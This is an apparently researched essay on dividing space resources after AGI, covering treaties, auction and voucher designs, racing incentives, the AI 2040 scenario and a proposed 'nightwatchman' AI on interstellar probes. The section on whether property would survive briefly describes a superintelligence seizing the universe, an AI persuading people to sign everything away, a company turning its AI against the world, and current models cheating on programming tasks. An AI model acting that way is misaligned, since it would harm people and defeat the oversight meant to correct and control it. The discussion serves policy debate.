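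For resources, this is close to the rule in *Pierson v. Post*. Ice in a lunar crater belongs to nobody until someone digs it out, and then it belongs to them. Where good sites are scarce, mining one can in effect give a country control of it. A few ridges near the Moon's south pole are in sunlight most of the time and lie close to craters that probably contain ice. Under the accords, a country can announce a safety zone around its equipment and ask others to coordinate with it before they enter. The zone is not territory and is supposed to be temporary, but a second country would still find it hard to mine the same crater.

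*How do we settle the final frontier?* (Salter, 2026) suggests that private settlements may be easier to reconcile with the Outer Space Treaty than public ones, because Article II refers only to national appropriation. However, the treaty also makes governments responsible for what their citizens do in space, and a settler whose government cannot grant title to land would have trouble defending a claim in court.

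The Moon Agreement of 1979 was meant to close these gaps. It requires its members to set up an international system for lunar resources when mining is about to become feasible. O'Brien's *Beyond UNISPACE* points out that one of the system's main purposes would be to share the benefits equitably among the members. But fewer than 20 countries belong, and, as with the seabed, the countries most able to mine have stayed out, including the United States, Russia and China.

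*Developing a Global Order for Space Resources* (2021) argues that a first-come, first-served rule would bring only limited benefit to the international community, and proposes rules that develop in stages, starting with one for pioneers. The UN committee on outer space is still discussing the subject. On September 24, 2026, it held the first of six meetings planned between its regular sessions, according to *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026). The committee decides by consensus, as the Antarctic Treaty countries do.

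National plans are moving faster. Salter reports that NASA has promised roughly $20 billion over seven years for a base at the lunar south pole. On November 3, President Trump issued a proclamation asserting American aspirations to settle the solar system and beyond (Smith 2026, *Trump Issues "American Declaration of Freedom in Space"*). The proclamation does not override Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, but any country can leave the treaty on one year's notice.

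### The plan in *AI 2040*

The most detailed attempt to plan the division of space is part of *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way. They delay it until 2040, and people then use its advice to divide the stars. The team put this material in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance rather than the main text. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that they worried that discussing which type of auction should determine who gets how many galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

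Critics of the plan describe several of the supplement's ideas for keeping people from competing for bargaining power during the transition to AGI. One is to release 10 percent of space at first, another 10 percent after a century and another 10 percent after a millennium. Another would set aside 10 percent for people who had behaved altruistically. Everyone could also receive claims they could trade for assets on Earth, perhaps after a waiting period. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* says the project was still updating its supplements in late September, so these details may have changed.

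In the epilogue, some people buy other people's galaxies, and those who were rich before AGI end up controlling much of space. Even the poorest are rich by today's standards. Critics object that this would again give people a reason to compete before AGI, because money held when AGI arrives could later buy galaxies.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who founded the investment firm Situational Awareness, said he was saving money to buy entire galaxies (Landymore, 2026, *Least Delusional AI Investor Said He's Saving Money to Buy Entire Galaxies*). *The connections that turned a precocious teen into the fallen Nostradamus*, published by The Currency, reports that he had been telling people this at San Francisco dinner parties for years. His plans are weak evidence of what AI companies do, but they show that at least one investor already expects money saved now to buy resources in space.

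### What different designs would reward today

Resources in space could be auctioned, as radio frequencies are, but an auction favors people who are already rich when it opens. By one rough estimate, there is enough matter within reach for 20 billion galaxies the size of the Milky Way. The world's total wealth is about $480 trillion, so if people spent all of it, a galaxy would cost about $24,000. If galaxies sold for much less, a later government could call the sale unfair and cancel it.

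If everyone gets an equal, tradable claim, rich people can still buy more. How much more depends on the price others will accept. Suppose 8 billion people have one claim each, and wealthy buyers have $50 trillion to spend. They could buy every claim at $6,250 each, but only about a tenth of them at $60,000. Some readers of *AI 2040* therefore doubt that most people would sell.

Russia's experience suggests that many people would sell their claims to space resources. In 1992 the government gave every citizen a voucher with a face value of 10,000 rubles, which they could exchange for shares in state companies or sell immediately. Inflation was wiping out most of the value of people's savings, and few could judge what a share in a Soviet factory might be worth. Many sold cheaply, and vouchers soon traded below their face value. Within a decade a small number of owners controlled much of Russian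 industry.

Early voucher sales only partly explain why ownership of Russian companies became so concentrated after privatization. Managers and workers could buy a majority of their own company's shares on favorable terms. In 1995 the government also pledged stakes in some of the best oil and metal companies to banks as security for loans, and the banks kept the stakes when it did not repay. A ban on selling vouchers would not have prevented either. But the reasons people sold early would apply even more strongly to a galaxy, because nobody can value one and it would earn its owner nothing for a very long time. A waiting period would help only if people had more money and better information by the end of it.

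Some critics would permanently ban sales of space claims, including indirect sales through loans or thousand-year leases. Existing bans on selling organs and on signing away Social Security benefits are precedents. The critics argue that resources in space could buy longer life as well as luxury, because energy could keep a person's mind running, so someone with 1,000 galaxies might live about 1,000 times as long as someone with one. If they are right, the value of extra resources falls much more slowly than logarithmic utility implies, and a guaranteed minimum would do less to weaken the incentive to race.

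A ban on sales would stop people from using money made in the AI race to buy other people's stars. But most owners would still need someone to develop their claims. If a claim could produce 100 and only one company had the necessary machines, that company could charge 90 for the work and leave the owner with 10. The ban would therefore have to come with competition among developers or a limit on fees.

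Dividing space by population rewards having more people. That matters little while people reproduce slowly, but AI might make it possible to copy minds. If two countries each have 100 million people and one adds 100 million digital citizens, its share rises from half to two-thirds. Governments could instead count all copies of a person as one, or use the population on a past date.

Population shares would also be hard for the United States to accept, because Americans are about 4 percent of the world's people. In Forethought's example, the winner of the race controls 10,000 units and the loser controls 1, so a 4 percent share is 400 units. Even with logarithmic utility, the United States would prefer to race if it thought its chance of winning was above 65 percent.

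Only one of these designs, a share for altruistic conduct, would reward people for behaving well before AGI. Ten percent is probably too little to change their behavior on its own. In the simple contest between two equal rivals, if the winner gets the other 90 percent, a side that races can expect to keep 22.5 percent of the total after what it spends on racing, so it would not drop out for 10 percent. The reward could matter more if fixed shares had already removed most of the reason to race. Somebody would also have to judge who had been altruistic, a weakness this design shares with broadcasting hearings.

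### Holding back 90 percent

Releasing resources in space in stages could reduce the value of an early lead, but the effect depends on how people expect to divide the later portions. Suppose all the resources in space are worth 100 to either of two equal rivals. The winner of the AI race gets resources worth 10 immediately, and the other 90 are divided in a later round. For simplicity, the rivals value later resources as much as early ones. The table shows what each side would spend in the simple contest.

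| How the other 90 are divided | Spending now | Spending later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later round: the first winner gets all 100 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Equal shares | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| A new contest on equal terms | 2.5 | 22.5 | 25 |
| A new contest in which the first winner's effort counts four times as much | 16 | 14.4 | 30.4 |

If shares in the later round are equal, the delay removes nine-tenths of the spending. If the later round is instead a new contest on equal terms, the delay only postpones the race. Even that could be very valuable, because the first race is the one in which people might build AI without enough precautions.

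The last row is the worst for both sides. The winner of the first race has an 80 percent chance of winning the later contest, so winning the first race is worth 64 more than losing it. Each side spends 16 on the first race and then has to spend again on the later contest. Together they waste more than if the first winner had taken everything.

This is also the more realistic of the two contests, since a country that won the AI race would probably have more factories, rockets and computing power when the next round began. Holding resources back therefore works best if governments settle the later shares in advance, or choose a method that does not reward past success, such as a lottery. But doing so gives up some of the flexibility that made delay attractive, since people in later centuries might have better ideas about how to use the resources.

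The rivals also have to believe that the first winner will leave the reserve alone. If they think there is a 50% chance that the winner will ignore it and take all 100, the expected gap between winning and losing is 55 even when equal later shares are promised, and each side spends 13.75 now.

### Whether property would survive

All these designs assume that a claim made before superintelligence would still be honored afterward. *On owning galaxies* argues that it probably would not. Property rights are entries in government records, and they last only while someone with enough power upholds them. The Aztecs were rich, but the Spanish had the stronger army and took their gold. A superintelligence that wanted the universe for itself would have no more reason to respect shares in OpenAI than the Spanish had to respect Aztec property. Even an AI that nominally respected contracts could persuade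 people to sign everything away. And an AI that cared about humanity would have no obvious reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it arrived.

Alexander replied that the survival of property is one of many possible outcomes and worth planning for. He agreed that nobody would own anything if AI turned against people, but pointed out that companies are trying to build AI that follows a written specification, which tells it to serve users and obey the law. If that works, and the AI becomes superintelligent before anyone has time to design a new system, today's institutions could survive. The people in charge would mostly be rich and would want to keep the existing order. A chief executive who tried to use the AI to seize personal power would need skilled safety researchers to cooperate and stay quiet, and such researchers have often quit and criticized their employers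 over much less serious matters.

Others were not persuaded. Some pointed out that current models have not fully absorbed their specifications, since they still cheat on programming tasks. One asked whether a whole company might turn its AI against the rest of the world, which would not require a chief executive to deceive the staff. Another noted that new elites often replace old ones after major technological changes. The small committee that ends up in charge in one of the AI Futures Project's earlier scenarios might have little need for shareholders.

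If people came to believe that property would not survive, they would have less reason to save for galaxies. But anyone who expected the controllers of AI to ignore all earlier claims would have even more reason to race to become one of them. A division of space would reassure such people only if the AI systems themselves were built to enforce it.

### Enforcing claims between the stars

Distance would make any division hard to enforce. Empires have held together when messages took up to about three months to arrive, but a message to even the nearest star takes more than four years. If someone in the Andromeda galaxy broke an agreement, people on Earth would not find out for more than two million years.

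Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops an idea from the *AI 2040* supplement. Every probe that leaves the solar system would have to carry a superintelligent AI, the nightwatchman, powerful enough to stop anyone in the new colony from breaking a short list of rules. It would protect other people's property and prevent the colony from creating suffering on an enormous scale or doing anything that might destroy the universe. It would also stop new probes from leaving without a nightwatchman of their own. The colonists would govern themselves in all other matters.

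The rules could limit racing. Without a limit, settlers might use much of a star's energy to get their probes to the next system slightly sooner, and the energy used would cancel out the gain from arriving first. This is another case of rent dissipation, though Forethought says it is unclear how much energy settlers could waste this way.

The safety rules would have to be extraordinarily reliable. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* warns that small risks add up across hundreds of thousands of independent star systems. If each of 100,000 systems had a one in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster that spread to all the others, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63 percent. Property rules could fail more often, as long as a thief could not keep expanding.

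Forethought acknowledges that the proposal would lock in the nightwatchmen's rules. If the rules were too hard to change, they could block moral progress, but if they were too easy to change, someone might rewrite them for their own benefit. A bug shared by every nightwatchman could endanger every colony at once. Using different designs would reduce that danger but make it more likely that at least one was flawed. The proposal would also involve extensive surveillance. Forethought says it would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the AI could enforce only the narrow rules.

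The nightwatchmen would have to be ready before anyone launched the first probe that could start a race, because a nightwatchman sent later might never catch up with it. Forethought therefore suggests delaying expansion until people have agreed on the rules. The delay would have to be enforced on Earth, and a country with 99 percent of the world's launch capacity could do that. That country could also use the same power to write the rules alone, so its rivals would want a say in them before it had that much control.
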